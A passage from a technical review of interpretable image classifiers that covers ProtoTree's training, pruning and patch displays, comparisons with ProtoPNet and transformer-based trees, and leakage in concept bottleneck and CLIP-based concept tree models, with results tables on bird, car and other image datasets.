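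and to the left with the remaining probability. A distance of 0.1 gives the right branch 0.90, and a distance of 2.0 gives it 0.14. The right branch therefore means "found" and the left branch "not found", with the two equally likely at a distance of about 0.69. Only the nearest patch counts, so it makes no difference where in the image the match is or how many there are. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, print the formula with the squared distance, which would give 0.99 and 0.02 instead. Anyone rebuilding the model should check the code.

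Routing is soft during training, so an image reaches all the leaves, each with some probability. Every leaf $\ell$ has a fixed set of class probabilities, $\sigma(c_\ell)$, where $c_\ell$ holds one learned number per class and $\sigma$ is the softmax. The prediction is the average over all leaves,

$$\hat{y}(x) = \sum_\ell \pi_\ell(x)\,\sigma(c_\ell)$$

weighted by the probability $\pi_\ell(x)$ of reaching each one. Since the leaves are the same for every image, the distances at the nodes are all that the tree uses to tell one image from another.

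### Training the prototypes and the leaves

Gradient descent adjusts the prototypes and the network together to lower the cross-entropy, though most of the network stays frozen for the first 30 passes through the data. The method needs only class labels, but Nauta and colleagues also used CUB's bounding boxes to crop extra training images around each bird.

The leaves learn by a different rule, because training them by gradient descent as well gave worse results. The rule is

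$$c_\ell \leftarrow \sum_{(x,y)} \frac{\sigma(c_\ell) \odot y \odot \pi_\ell(x)}{\hat{y}(x)}$$

where $y$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and the multiplication and division work class by class. It amounts to a vote. Each training image has one vote for its true class, and the leaves share it in proportion to how much each contributed to that class's probability. Suppose a photograph of a cardinal reaches leaf A with probability 0.8 and leaf B with 0.2, and the leaves give "cardinal" 0.9 and 0.3. Their contributions are 0.72 and 0.06, so A gets 0.92 of the vote and B gets 0.08.

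The totals then go through the softmax, which exaggerates differences. With 200 species, a leaf with ten votes for one species and none for the rest gives that species a probability of 99%, while a leaf with no votes gives every species 0.5%. This probably explains why nearly all trained leaves either put almost all their probability on one class or are close to uniform. Nauta and colleagues update the leaves after every small batch of images instead of in a separate pass, which roughly halves the training time.

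### Pruning the tree

Nauta and colleagues delete every leaf whose highest class probability is at most 0.01, because near-uniform leaves carry almost no information. If this removes every leaf in a branch, they also delete the branch's prototypes and the node above it, which has only one branch left.

They tested the method on CUB and on Stanford Cars, a set of about 16,000 photographs of 196 car models. The accuracies are for the finished trees, averaged over five runs:

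| Height | Prototypes before pruning | CUB, prototypes left | CUB, accuracy | Cars, prototypes left | Cars, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 127 | 41.8% | 127 | 53.8% |
| 8 | 255 | 200 | 81.0% | 195 | 85.0% |
| 9 | 511 | 202 | 82.2% | 195 | 85.6% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 203 | 82.0% | 196 | 86.1% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 207 | 82.4% | 195 | 86.6% |

A tree of height 7 has only 128 leaves, fewer than the number of classes in either dataset. For their main results, Nauta and colleagues chose height 9 for birds and height 11 for cars. Pruning removes 60.5% of the prototypes from the bird tree and 90.5% from the car tree, and changes accuracy by about a hundredth of a percentage point.

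After pruning, the tree has about as many prototypes as there are classes, whatever its starting height. A binary tree always has one more leaf than inner nodes, so a tree with 195 prototypes has 196 leaves, one for each car model. The pruned tree is therefore close to the smallest binary tree with a leaf for every class, and its size doesn't show how many visual concepts the task needs. The average of about eight tests per image also follows from the number of classes, since a perfectly balanced tree with 200 leaves needs 7.6.

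It also means that nearly every species has a single path. In many species males and females look quite different, but photographs of both have to pass the same tests to reach the right leaf.

### From vectors to pictures

To show a prototype to people, Nauta and colleagues replace it with the nearest patch vector from the training images. The tree then routes images using the vector of a real patch, and the picture in the node comes from the same photograph as that patch. The replacement makes no measurable difference, because the average distance between a prototype and its nearest training patch is only 0.002 on CUB.

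The search considers only photographs from classes predicted by leaves below the node. Without this restriction, the nearest patch can come from a species outside that branch, which would confuse a reader. The restriction doesn't affect accuracy, and the patch it selects is almost as close to the prototype as the one an unrestricted search would find. But if patches from different species match a node equally well, showing only the one from an expected species makes the node's response seem more specific than it is.

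### Switching to hard routing

There are two ways to convert the trained soft tree into a hard one. The first picks the leaf with the highest path probability and shows the path to it. The second greedily goes right at any node where the probability of "found" exceeds 0.5. Fidelity here is the share of test images for which the hard and soft versions of the tree predict the same class.

| Routing | CUB, accuracy | CUB, fidelity | Cars, accuracy | Cars, fidelity |
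|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 82.20% | | 86.58% | |
| Most probable leaf | 82.19% | 0.999 | 86.58% | 1.000 |
| Greedy | 82.07% | 0.987 | 86.43% | 0.992 |

These losses are small compared with the drop of up to 3.3 points that hard routing caused in neural-backed trees. This is probably because each leaf gives nearly all its probability to one class and the prediction is an average over the leaves. To give the right species a probability of 95% after eight tests, the tree needs branch probabilities that average more than 0.99 along the path, so training pushes the probabilities at the nodes towards 0 or 1.

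The greedy version gives better explanations, although it is slightly less accurate. Choosing the most probable leaf requires computing every path, so the choice depends on nodes that the explanation leaves out. A greedy path on CUB has between three and nine tests, and no node outside it affects the answer.

### Comparison with ProtoPNet

ProtoTree bases its prototypes on those of ProtoPNet, a 2019 model without a tree. Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) describe ProtoPNet in *This looks like what?*, a survey of 53 papers on such models. ProtoPNet measures how similar each prototype is to its best-matching image patch, then scores each class by adding up these similarities with learned weights. It has ten prototypes per class, or 2,000 for CUB.

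A sum of 2,000 terms is too long to read easily, so ProtoPNet's explanations show only the few strongest matches. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, show how this can mislead. In their example, a model with five prototypes tells emperor penguins from royal penguins. In one image, the strongest match is a royal penguin's beak, with a similarity of 8, and the model predicts "royal" by 115 to 47. A second image has the same strongest match, but two emperor prototypes have similarities of 6 and 7 instead of 1 and 3, so the model predicts "emperor" by 137 to 115. An explanation that showed only the beak match would be the same for both images, even though the predictions differ.

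A greedy path through a tree cannot fail this way, because any two images with the same results on the same tests end at the same leaf. This is an advantage over a weighted sum. But the tests measure distances between vectors, so two images that follow the same path may not look alike to a person.

On accuracy, Nauta and colleagues report:

| Model | CUB, accuracy | CUB, prototypes | Cars, accuracy | Cars, prototypes |
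|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 79.2% | 2,000 | 86.1% | 1,960 |
| ProtoTree | 82.2% | 202 | 86.6% | 195 |
| Three ProtoPNets | 84.8% | 6,000 | 91.4% | 5,880 |
| Three ProtoTrees | 86.6% | 605 | 90.3% | 586 |
| Five ProtoTrees | 87.2% | 1,008 | 91.5% | 977 |
| Best ordinary network listed | 87.5% | | 93.8% | |

The tenfold reduction in prototypes is solid, but the three-point lead on CUB is less certain. ProtoPNet's figures come from ResNet34, while ProtoTree used the larger ResNet50, pretrained for the birds on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. Other results for ProtoPNet with ResNet50 don't settle how much of the lead is due to the network. Xu-Darme and colleagues trained both models with the iNaturalist version and got 83.1% for ProtoTree and 72.5% for ProtoPNet, but their ProtoPNet did worse than the original had with the smaller network, so it may have been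 poorly tuned. *ViTree* (Lao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists 81.1% for ProtoPNet, which would shrink the lead to about a point. It marks that figure as an ensemble result, but it marks ProtoTree's 82.2% the same way even though that figure comes from single trees, so the label may not be reliable.

Averaging several trees raises accuracy by four or five points, but classifying a bird then takes up to 45 tests instead of nine. On cars, three ProtoPNets together are still more accurate than three ProtoTrees.

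### What the picture in a node leaves open

The picture in a node is one example of what the node matches. With greedy routing, any patch within a distance of about 0.69 counts as a match. The picture shows the centre of that region, but nothing shows where it ends. A reader sees one match and no near misses, so they have to guess whether colour, shape or texture made the difference.

Nauta and colleagues could not always tell what a prototype in their own trees had matched. When one tree classified a photograph of a Tree Swallow, it detected the sixth prototype on the path, but the match could have been either the bird's white chest or a curved branch. In another tree, the Mallard and the Ruby-throated Hummingbird share a green prototype. Colour is the obvious guess for the shared feature, since the birds have little else in common, but this guess relies on knowing the birds rather than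 on the picture.

Showing several matching patches instead of one helps somewhat, but Elhadri and colleagues point out that the reader still has to work out what the patches have in common. They also describe a newer model that separates colour from the other cues but leaves shape and texture mixed. They reproduce an example from a study with people in which a ProtoTree gave similarity scores of 0.960 to 0.993 to patches that may not look alike to people.

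Left branches are even harder to understand. One tree classifies a bird as a Scarlet Tanager if it has a red chest, a black wing and no black stripe near the eye. To understand the last step, a reader has to know everything that would have counted as a stripe, but the tree shows only one picture of a stripe.

Nauta and colleagues report that prototypes near the root are sometimes less clear than those near the leaves, and suggest that the tree's binary structure is the cause. Each node has to use one patch to divide the images that reach it into two groups. This is especially hard because the pruned trees have nearly one leaf per species. If the root splits 200 species evenly, its prototype has to match something in almost every photograph of 100 species, regardless of the bird's sex or the viewing angle, and in almost no photograph of the other 100, but no visible part of a bird meets both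 conditions. Nauta and colleagues propose trying trees with more than two branches and several prototypes per node.

Some nodes use patches that show no bird. One node separates the Gray Catbird from the Black Tern with a patch showing a green leaf. Nauta and colleagues interpret this as a learned bias that the tree makes visible, since the terns in the training photographs are usually surrounded by sky or water. In the path for a White-breasted Nuthatch, one of the five matches is a patch of sky.

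### Checking whether the picture shows the right place

This reading assumes that the node responded to the leaf in the picture. ProtoTree makes the picture by finding the best-matching position on the 7-by-7 grid and cropping the photograph at the same relative position. On a 224-pixel image, each grid position corresponds to a 32-by-32-pixel square. But the numbers at that position come from many layers of convolution, each drawing in more of the surroundings, so they may depend on the whole image.

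Xu-Darme and colleagues tested the display against two methods that trace the similarity score back through the network to individual pixels. SmoothGrads averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and PRP (prototype relevance propagation) passes the score down layer by layer according to fixed rules. The researchers ran two tests:

- **Deletion.** They blackened the pixels that each method ranked highest, in steps of 0.1% up to 2% of the image, and measured how much of the similarity score remained. If a method has found the right pixels, the score should fall sharply.
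- **Overlap with the bird.** They took the top 2% of pixels and counted a patch as background if less than 5% of it lay within the outline of the bird, which CUB supplies for every photograph.

The short version of the study, *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), adds randomly ranked pixels as a baseline. The table below shows the results for a ProtoTree trained on CUB. In each cell, the first figure is for the prototypes' own pictures and the second is for the matching patches in test images.

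| Method | Average share of similarity left after deletion | Patches that count as background |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree's display | 0.98, 0.95 | 35.4%, 51.9% |
| SmoothGrads | 0.91, 0.82 | 8.7%, 14.5% |
| PRP | 0.78, 0.65 | 0.5%, 0.5% |
| Random pixels | 0.99, 0.98 | not given |

Blackening the pixels that the display points to hardly changes the score, and has little more effect than blackening random pixels. On cars the display did only slightly better, with 0.96 and 0.91. ProtoPNet's display did better. With ResNet50 and photographs cropped to the bird, blackening the pixels it points to left 0.39 of the similarity, against 0.77 for random pixels.

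Part of the problem is that ProtoTree's prototypes depend on an area larger than one grid square. Their average similarity fell below a fifth of its original value only after PRP had removed about 7% of the image. This area equals a square with 59-pixel sides, more than three times the area of one grid square. Xu-Darme and colleagues suggest that prototypes shared by many classes cannot focus on small details. In *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) argue that the prototypes of ProtoPNet and its descendants correspond to the whole image, even when their heat maps highlight only part of it.

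In the second test, more than a third of the tree's prototypes seem to show background when judged by the display, but only one does with PRP. Xu-Darme and colleagues conclude that imprecise pictures create a false impression of bias. One of their examples is a node that seems to compare only tree branches but also responds to the bird.

That conclusion holds for patches that appear to miss the bird, but it doesn't rule out all influence from the background. A patch counts as relevant if at least 5% of it overlaps the bird, so up to 95% can be background. The two tracing methods also give very different figures for the same prototypes, 8.7% and 0.5%. PRP did better in the deletion test, so it is more trustworthy, but most of the similarity remained even after the pixels it ranked highest were deleted.

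The green leaf therefore has at least two readings. The node may respond to leaves, as Nauta and colleagues thought, or to a grey bird among leaves, with the display pointing slightly to one side of the bird. Their picture is weak evidence for the first reading because it came from the display that did little better than chance. The bias may still exist, since leaves would help to tell a catbird from a tern. To test this, someone could paint the leaves out of catbird photographs, or place a catbird over water, and see which branch the image takes. No one seems to have done this for that node.

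The same doubt applies to patches that look right. A patch that frames a wing comes from the same display method, so its node may depend on the sky around the bird.

### Whether matching patches show the same part

A wrong location would matter less if a prototype matched the same thing every time. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023), which has the same first author as ProtoTree, tested this. It took the ten images most similar to each prototype and measured *purity*, the share in which the 32-by-32 patch contained the centre of the same annotated part, such as an eye or a wing. With ResNet50, purity on the training images was 0.44 for ProtoPNet and 0.13 for ProtoTree, the lowest of the five models compared.

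They explain low purity with a toy example. In a set of drawings, children are happy if there is a sun or a dog, and sad otherwise. A model that is rewarded for having few prototypes may learn a single one that matches both suns and dogs, because both indicate a happy child. ProtoTree has a tenth of ProtoPNet's prototypes and has to send all photographs of a species down one path, so it is under more pressure to merge different features in this way.

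But 0.13 probably makes ProtoTree look worse than it is. The purity test uses the same grid squares as the display, and Xu-Darme and colleagues found that about half of the displayed test patches missed the bird almost entirely. Such a patch contains no bird part, even if the node responded to one. A prototype for "anything bright blue" would also get a low score, although people could easily understand it. Measuring purity again with PRP's locations would separate these causes.

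PIP-Net, the model that Nauta and colleagues proposed instead, has no tree. It first learns, without class labels, to assign the same prototype to two altered versions of the same patch. It then adds up points for the prototypes it finds, as on a scoring sheet. Its purity was 0.63 with ResNet50 and 0.92 with ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. The ConvNeXt version reached 84.3% accuracy on CUB with 495 prototypes, about ten of which contributed to any one prediction. So a model can have fairly pure prototypes and short explanations without a tree, though the absence of a part cannot count as evidence on a scoring sheet.

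### Later trees with patches in their nodes

Most later trees use a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to update each patch's vector with information from the other patches. The table gives the accuracies that Lao and colleagues list. Swin-B is a vision transformer.

| Model | Network | What a node holds | CUB | Cars |
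|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | ResNet50 | A prototype | 82.2% | 86.6% |
| ACNet | ResNet50 | Attention, no prototype | 88.1% | 94.6% |
| ViT-NeT | Swin-B | A prototype | 91.6% | 95.0% |
| ViTree | Swin-B | Attention that picks one patch | 92.0% | 95.1% |
| No tree | Swin-B | | 91.2% | 94.5% |

ACNet, from *Attention Convolutional Binary Neural Tree*, is a precursor that uses soft routing. The two transformer trees are about ten points more accurate than ProtoTree on CUB, but they add less than a point to the accuracy of Swin-B alone.

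*ViT-NeT* (Kim, Ko and Nam, 2022) keeps ProtoTree's basic test, in which a node compares its prototype with the nearest patch, but changes the branches and leaves. Each branch transforms the patch vectors before passing them on, so nodes at different depths compare their prototypes with different versions of the image. Each leaf computes its class probabilities, which are fixed in ProtoTree, from the transformed patches and a summary of the whole image taken directly from the transformer.

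The second change removes much of what made ProtoTree readable. Two images can follow the same path and get different classes, because each leaf is itself a classifier, and the prototypes on the path don't show why the leaf assigned one class rather than another. *ProtoPFormer* (2022) objects instead that ViT-NeT uses the transformer only to extract features and adds many parameters for the tree.

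ViTree, by Lao and colleagues, does not use prototypes. Each node uses attention to pick one patch of the image being classified and combines it with what the node above has passed down. A reader can follow the chosen patches in order without comparing them to other photographs. Lao and colleagues present ViTree as a tree with a single hard path, and choosing one leaf was more accurate on CUB than averaging all the leaves (92.03% against 91.57%).

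The nodes of ViTree don't test anything, however. The model computes all the branches, and a separate step then selects the leaf with the highest score. A tree of depth 6 has 64 leaves, too few for each of the 200 species to have its own, so a classifier still has to identify the species. The final answer also draws on the transformer's own prediction. The chosen patches show which parts of the image the model used, which is less informative than ProtoTree's "found" and "not found". Some patches show background, which Lao and colleagues attribute to the birds' habitats.

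Both models also have the problem that Xu-Darme and colleagues found, perhaps in a worse form. Attention mixes information between patches across the image, so the vector for a patch of wing may also describe the head or the water behind the bird.

### Recent work on what prototypes match

Work from 2025 and 2026 has focused more on improving prototypes than on improving trees. In *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) find that a class's prototypes tend to repeat one another. They make the prototypes more varied by clustering the features of large pretrained vision models. They also propose scores for how distinct a class's prototypes are and how much of the object those prototypes cover.

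*Personalized Interpretability* (2025) repairs prototypes after training. When one prototype matches two different things, such as a bird's head and its wing, the method splits it in two. Splitting ten such prototypes on CUB raised their purity from 0.84 to 0.90 without lowering accuracy. This would be harder in a tree, because each node holds only one prototype, so splitting it would mean adding a node and rearranging the branches below.

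*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) addresses the problem of location most directly, by changing what a patch vector can contain. It divides an object into parts and has a vision transformer process each part in isolation, so the rest of the image cannot affect a match. A picture of the part then shows everything the comparison used. The parts can still include a little background, such as a margin of sky around an aeroplane's wings.

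With six parts per bird, 99.2% of the training parts nearest to a prototype came from the prototype's own species. The prototypes seem to capture real markings, such as the red shoulder of the Red-winged Blackbird, but the 99.2% figure measures only whether the species match, not whether the markings do. Each prototype also belongs to one species and one part, which makes 1,200 prototypes for CUB. ProtoTree, by contrast, needs prototypes that many species share, which are sometimes harder to interpret.

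## Building a tree from concepts named in advance

People who read a ProtoTree have to work out what each patch represents. A builder can avoid this by naming the concepts before training. The builder lists concepts such as "black wing" and "pointed bill", obtains a detector for each one, and trains a tree to predict the class from the detectors' scores. However, a detector may respond to something other than the concept it is named after, and the tree can still classify well.

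### Concept bottlenecks

A *concept bottleneck* uses a network $g$ to turn an image $x$ into concept scores $\hat{c} = g(x)$, and a second model $f$ to predict the class from these scores alone, $\hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$. If $f$ is a decision tree, each node can test a single named concept.

A *soft* score is the detector's probability that the concept is present, such as 0.8 for "black wing". A *hard* score is yes or no, usually "yes" if that probability is above 0.5.

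There are three ways to train the two steps. In independent training, the detectors learn from images with concept labels, and the tree learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, the tree learns from the detectors' outputs instead, so it can adapt to their mistakes. Joint training adjusts both steps at once to reduce

$$L = L_Y + \lambda L_C$$

where $L_Y$ measures errors in the class and $L_C$ measures errors in the concepts. With a low $\lambda$, the network can distort its concept scores if that helps to get the class right.

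### Leakage

*Leakage* is information about the class that passes through the concept scores beyond what the concept names say. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, constructed a case that is simple enough to follow by hand. Their data are points in a plane, in four clusters:

| Centre of the cluster | Concept | Class | Soft score |
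|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −2) | absent | 0 | 0.12 |
| (1, −1) | absent | 1 | 0.27 |
| (1, 1) | present | 0 | 0.73 |
| (−1, 2) | present | 1 | 0.88 |

The scores in the last column come from a simplified detector that puts the vertical coordinate through the function $\sigma$. It detects the concept perfectly, since only the upper two clusters score above 0.5. The concept is useless for predicting the class, because both classes are equally common with and without it. Yet a tree can get the class of all four centres right by testing nothing else:

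```
Is the concept score above 0.5?
├─ yes: Is it above 0.8?
│       ├─ yes: class 1
│       └─ no:  class 0
└─ no:  Is it above 0.2?
        ├─ yes: class 1
        └─ no:  class 0
```

This works because a detector only has to score examples with the concept higher than examples without it. Points far from the boundary get more extreme scores, and in these data the distance from the boundary depends on the class.

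Lockhart and colleagues trained a small network as the detector. They classified each point by majority vote among the three training points with the most similar scores, rather than with a tree. Over 20 runs, accuracy averaged 85.6% with soft scores and 49.5%, no better than guessing, with hard scores.

The concept doesn't even have to occur in the data. In a second set of points, no example had the concept, and accuracy with soft scores was still 98.1%. The same happened when the task was to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones in images. The only concepts were "is a 3" and "is a 4", and the researchers removed all 3s and 4s from the data. Soft scores gave 67.3% accuracy and hard scores gave 50.5%.

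Hard scores stop the leak in these experiments, but they discard legitimate uncertainty. In a second set of points, one class contains only examples whose concept cannot be determined, so a score near 0.5 is a good reason to predict that class. Hard scores gave only 51.9% accuracy on this second set. Lockhart and colleagues therefore ran the detector many times with random parts of the network switched off and averaged the yes/no answers. This raised accuracy to 95.2% on the second set and left it at 49.7% on the original four clusters. Averaging the soft scores instead still leaked, giving 83.7% accuracy on the four clusters.

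### Why odd thresholds are a warning sign

Suppose a tree over soft scores contains the test "wing length above 0.37". The number is a threshold on a detector's probability that the wings are long, not on their measured length. Birds with scores of 0.40 and 0.30 go down different branches, although both scores mean "probably not long". The tree uses this threshold because it separated the classes well in training, but a reader can't tell from the words "wing length" why it did.

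The threshold of 0.37 may merely correct for a detector whose probabilities are generally too low, so that most long-winged birds score just above 0.37. A builder can rule out this explanation by calibrating the scores, so that about 70% of the images with a score of 0.7 show the concept. An odd threshold that remains after calibration is more suspicious, and so is a path that tests one concept at several thresholds, as every path in the tree above does.

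### Finding leakage with a tree

In *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024) define leakage as

$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c)$$

where $c$ holds the hard concepts, $\hat{c}$ the soft scores, and $H$ is the entropy, the remaining uncertainty about the class $y$ in bits. In the four clusters, the class is a coin flip for anyone who knows only the hard concept, so the first term is 1 bit. If the soft scores separate the clusters perfectly, the second term is 0 and the leakage is 1 bit.

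An obvious way to look for leakage is to grow one tree on hard concepts and another on soft scores, then compare them. This fails because the trees have no matching nodes. Even if both test the same concept at the root, a different threshold there divides the images differently, and everything below the root then differs too. Ragkousis and Parbhoo instead extend a single tree:

1. Train the concept detectors, and separately grow a tree on the true yes/no concept labels. This tree cannot contain leakage.
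2. Take the training images that end in one leaf. For the concepts tested on the path to that leaf, replace the yes/no labels with calibrated probabilities.
3. Try to grow a sub-tree from the leaf, with the same minimum number of images per leaf as before. The yes/no labels could not split this group any further, so a new first split has to come from the probabilities.
4. Measure the leakage of each new split by how much it reduces the entropy of the classes.

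On CUB, for example, Red-bellied and Red-headed Woodpeckers end up in the same leaf. The sub-tree separates them by whether the probability of "solid breast pattern" is above 70%. Red-headed Woodpeckers have a plain white breast, while many Red-bellied ones have orange spots, so the detector's lower confidence seems to reflect this difference. This kind of leakage still concerns the named feature, and a reader who knows the birds can make sense of it.

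Other leaks produce rules that make no sense. Ragkousis and Parbhoo also used intensive care records, with organ failure severity as the concepts. When leaves could contain as few as 30 patients, one rule made survival more likely if the probability of severe kidney failure was above 90%. They read such rules as a sign of noisy concept labels. With a minimum of 50 or 70 patients, the method found no leakage, and with 150 it found one plausible rule. The amount of leakage it finds depends heavily on the minimum leaf size.

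The table shows accuracy on three datasets. In the digit set, the concepts are shape measurements such as length and thickness, each sorted into small, medium and large. For CUB, the researchers kept only 45 of 112 concepts to imitate an incomplete list.

| Model | Digits | CUB | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree on hard concepts | 47.20% | 46.51% | 81.65% |
| The same tree with soft sub-trees | 49.62% | 47.39% | 82.05% |
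| Tree on soft scores throughout | 48.42% | 55.59% | 83.05% |
| Soft sub-trees, detectors trained jointly ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 83.16% | 56.55% | 82.55% |
| Network without a bottleneck | 99.99% | 84.35% | 92.74% |

Joint training on the digits raised class accuracy far above that of the hard tree, while concept accuracy fell from 89.94% to 83.38%. We would expect this if the concept scores had come to encode the class. A smaller test with only the digits 6, 8 and 9 shows which of the tree's 15 paths carry this class information. Three paths gained a sub-tree when the detectors were trained separately, and six did when they were trained jointly. The path with the largest leak under separate training went from 0.230 bits to 0.968 bits under joint training.

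The method confines leakage by design, because the hard tree above the sub-trees stays free of it, but it may not find all of the leakage. On CUB, the fully soft tree is 9.1 points more accurate than the hard tree, while the sub-trees add only 0.9 points. Some of the difference may come from the soft tree adapting to the detectors' mistakes. But the sub-trees use soft scores only for concepts already on the path, so the method misses leaks through any other concept. The CUB trees could also have leaves with a single image, so a split may fit a chance feature of the training photographs and still be counted as leakage.

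### Training detectors and tree together

A tree with soft routing can learn by gradient descent along with the concept detectors. Rodríguez, Cuéllar and Morales (*On the fusion of soft-decision-trees and concept-based models*, 2024) combined a convolutional network that extracts concepts with a soft decision tree that classifies the image. They tested several ways of training the two together and reported competitive results on two image sets. But every leaf in their tree contributes to the prediction, and Wang and Paschke point out in *Concept Flow Models* that every node receives all the concept scores, so a node doesn't correspond to a single named concept.

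Alaniz and Akata (2019), in *Explainable Observer-Classifier for Explainable Binary Decisions*, restrict the tree to one yes/no answer at a time. A network without access to the image picks an attribute from a fixed list, receives "yes" or "no" from a second network that has access to the image, updates its class prediction and picks the next attribute. The same series of answers always leads to the same next attribute, so the possible series form a decision tree. An extra loss pushes the answers toward human attribute labels, but only for attributes the tree uses.

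The researchers compared versions with and without this extra loss on CUB, on AWA2, which has 50 kinds of animal, and on aPY, which has everyday objects and animals:

| Model | AWA2 | aPY | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary network | 96.04% | 88.78% | 80.12% |
| Yes/no answers without names | 95.34% | 82.59% | 70.55% |
| Yes/no answers with names | 89.78% | 76.69% | 44.68% |
| Ordinary tree on predicted attributes | 73.92% | 59.90% | 4.87% |

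Requiring names lowers accuracy by about 6 points on AWA2 and aPY and 26 on CUB, whose species differ in small details. Results from the nameless version also show that hard answers don't fully prevent leakage. When class errors can shape the answers, a short series of bits can identify most birds, whatever the bits are named. Class errors still influence the answers in the named version, because it trains on class errors and attribute errors together.

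On CUB, the named answers agreed with the human labels 72.94% of the time, so more than a quarter of the steps in an average explanation were wrong by that standard. Agreement was higher for correctly classified images than for misclassified ones, by 13 points on AWA2 and 4 on CUB. Alaniz and Akata conclude that users could recognise wrong predictions by their flawed explanations. But much of the gap results from how agreement is measured, because the labels describe whole classes, and an image that the tree sends to the wrong class will usually have at least one answer that conflicts with its true class.

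### Concept Flow Models

The methods described so far need people to label concepts in images. Concept Flow Models, a different method from ConceptFlow (2025), instead detect concepts with CLIP, a model trained on captioned images. CLIP turns both images and phrases into vectors in one shared space. The more similar an image's vector is to a phrase's vector, the better the phrase should fit the image. The main experiments use a version of CLIP with a vision transformer and 512-dimensional vectors.

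Wang and Paschke first build the tree. They average the CLIP vectors of each class's training images and cluster these averages with Ward linkage, whereas neural-backed decision trees cluster class weight vectors. They then remove inner nodes that join very similar groups, so the remaining nodes can have many branches.

A language model then supplies candidate concepts by listing visual features for each class. At each node, the method combines the lists for all classes below it and discards near-duplicates and any phrase that contains a class name. For each node, it then fits a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and keeps the phrases with the largest weights.

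An image with the vector $\tilde{z}$, scaled to length 1, moves from node $v$ to its child $v_j$ with probability

$$p_{v \to v_j}(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{(\tilde{z}\,\tilde{C}_v^{\top})\,W_v}{T_v}\right)_j$$

The rows of $\tilde{C}_v$ are the vectors of the node's concepts, so the product in brackets gives the image's similarity to each one. $W_v$ holds one learned weight for each pair of concept and child, and the learned number $T_v$ controls how concentrated the probability is on the highest-scoring child. Suppose a node has the concepts "fur" and "wheels", with similarities of 0.28 and 0.20. If the weights are 10 and −10 for "animal" and −10 and 10 for "vehicle", the scores are 0.8 for "animal" and −0.8 for "vehicle". With $T_v = 1$, "animal" gets a probability of 0.83, and with $T_v = 0.5$ it gets 0.96.

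The score of class $l$ is the product of the probabilities along its path, times a learned factor $b_l$:

$$p_{v_0 \to l}(x) = \left(\prod_{(v \to v_j)\ \text{on the path to}\ l} p_{v \to v_j}(x)\right) b_l$$

Training adjusts $W_v$, $T_v$ and $b_l$ to raise the score of the correct class and leaves CLIP unchanged. The loss as printed has no lower limit, because raising every $b_l$ always reduces it. The code presumably rescales the scores, and anyone rebuilding the model should check how.

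Wang and Paschke compared their trees with LaBo, a flat bottleneck that also gets its concepts from a language model. "Effective concepts" is the average number of concepts that contribute to predicting a class. UCF-101 has images of 101 human actions.

| Image set | Concepts in total | Linear classifier on CLIP | LaBo | Concept Flow Model | Effective concepts, LaBo | Effective concepts, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
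| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 94.59% | 90.93% | 91.59% | 58 | 7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 77.53% | 70.98% | 72.29% | 184 | 55 |
| UCF-101 | 202 | 95.00% | 84.62% | 84.60% | 191 | 46 |
| CUB | 400 | 71.68% | 65.13% | 65.68% | 358 | 109 |
| TinyImageNet | 400 | 75.25% | 69.86% | 70.79% | 369 | 92 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 73.03% | 72.86% | 72.88% | 868 | 339 |

The trees match the flat bottleneck's accuracy with far fewer concepts per class. Almost all of the accuracy lost relative to the plain linear classifier comes from the concepts, not the tree. Without the concept vectors, the tree reached 94.67% on CIFAR-10 and 72.14% on CUB, within about 0.3 points of a linear classifier in the same test.

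But 109 weighted phrases are still too many for a person to follow. The trees are also very shallow, with four inner nodes in most of these tests and five for ImageNet. With 200 bird species, four nodes have about 51 branches each on average, so the tree separates species mostly in what is effectively a flat bottleneck near the bottom. More inner nodes would shorten the lists, but accuracy falls because each node gets fewer concepts from the same total.

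The best result for someone reading the tree comes from CIFAR-10, where a penalty on the weights reduced the number of effective concepts to three and the tree kept 90.61% accuracy. PCBM, a flat bottleneck that takes its concepts from a public database of word relations, fell to 84.41% with the same number of concepts.

### Replacing the concepts with random words

If the concepts' meanings matter, replacing the concepts with nonsense should lower accuracy. Wang and Paschke tested this using phrases of one to five random dictionary words.

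The node formula shows why nonsense can work. Moving the brackets gives

$$(\tilde{z}\,\tilde{C}_v^{\top})\,W_v = \tilde{z}\,(\tilde{C}_v^{\top} W_v)$$

so a node is a linear classifier on the CLIP vector, and its weights have to be mixtures of the concept vectors. A few concepts allow only a few mixtures. But 512 independent vectors can produce any weights at all in a space with 512 dimensions, whatever the phrases mean. The names then place no limit on what the node computes.

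On CIFAR-10, a flat bottleneck reached 89.78% with only 64 random phrases, and a tree with the same total reached 75.95%. The results for the other tests were:

| Image set | Flat, random phrases | Tree, random phrases | Gain from real concepts, LaBo | Gain from real concepts, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.20% | 76.46% | 1.9% | 19.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.50% | 62.00% | 3.6% | 16.6% |
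| UCF-101 | 79.15% | 72.76% | 6.9% | 16.3% |
| CUB | 52.23% | 47.08% | 24.7% | 39.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 68.78% | 64.89% | 1.6% | 9.1% |
| ImageNet | 72.82% | 69.61% | 0.1% | 4.7% |

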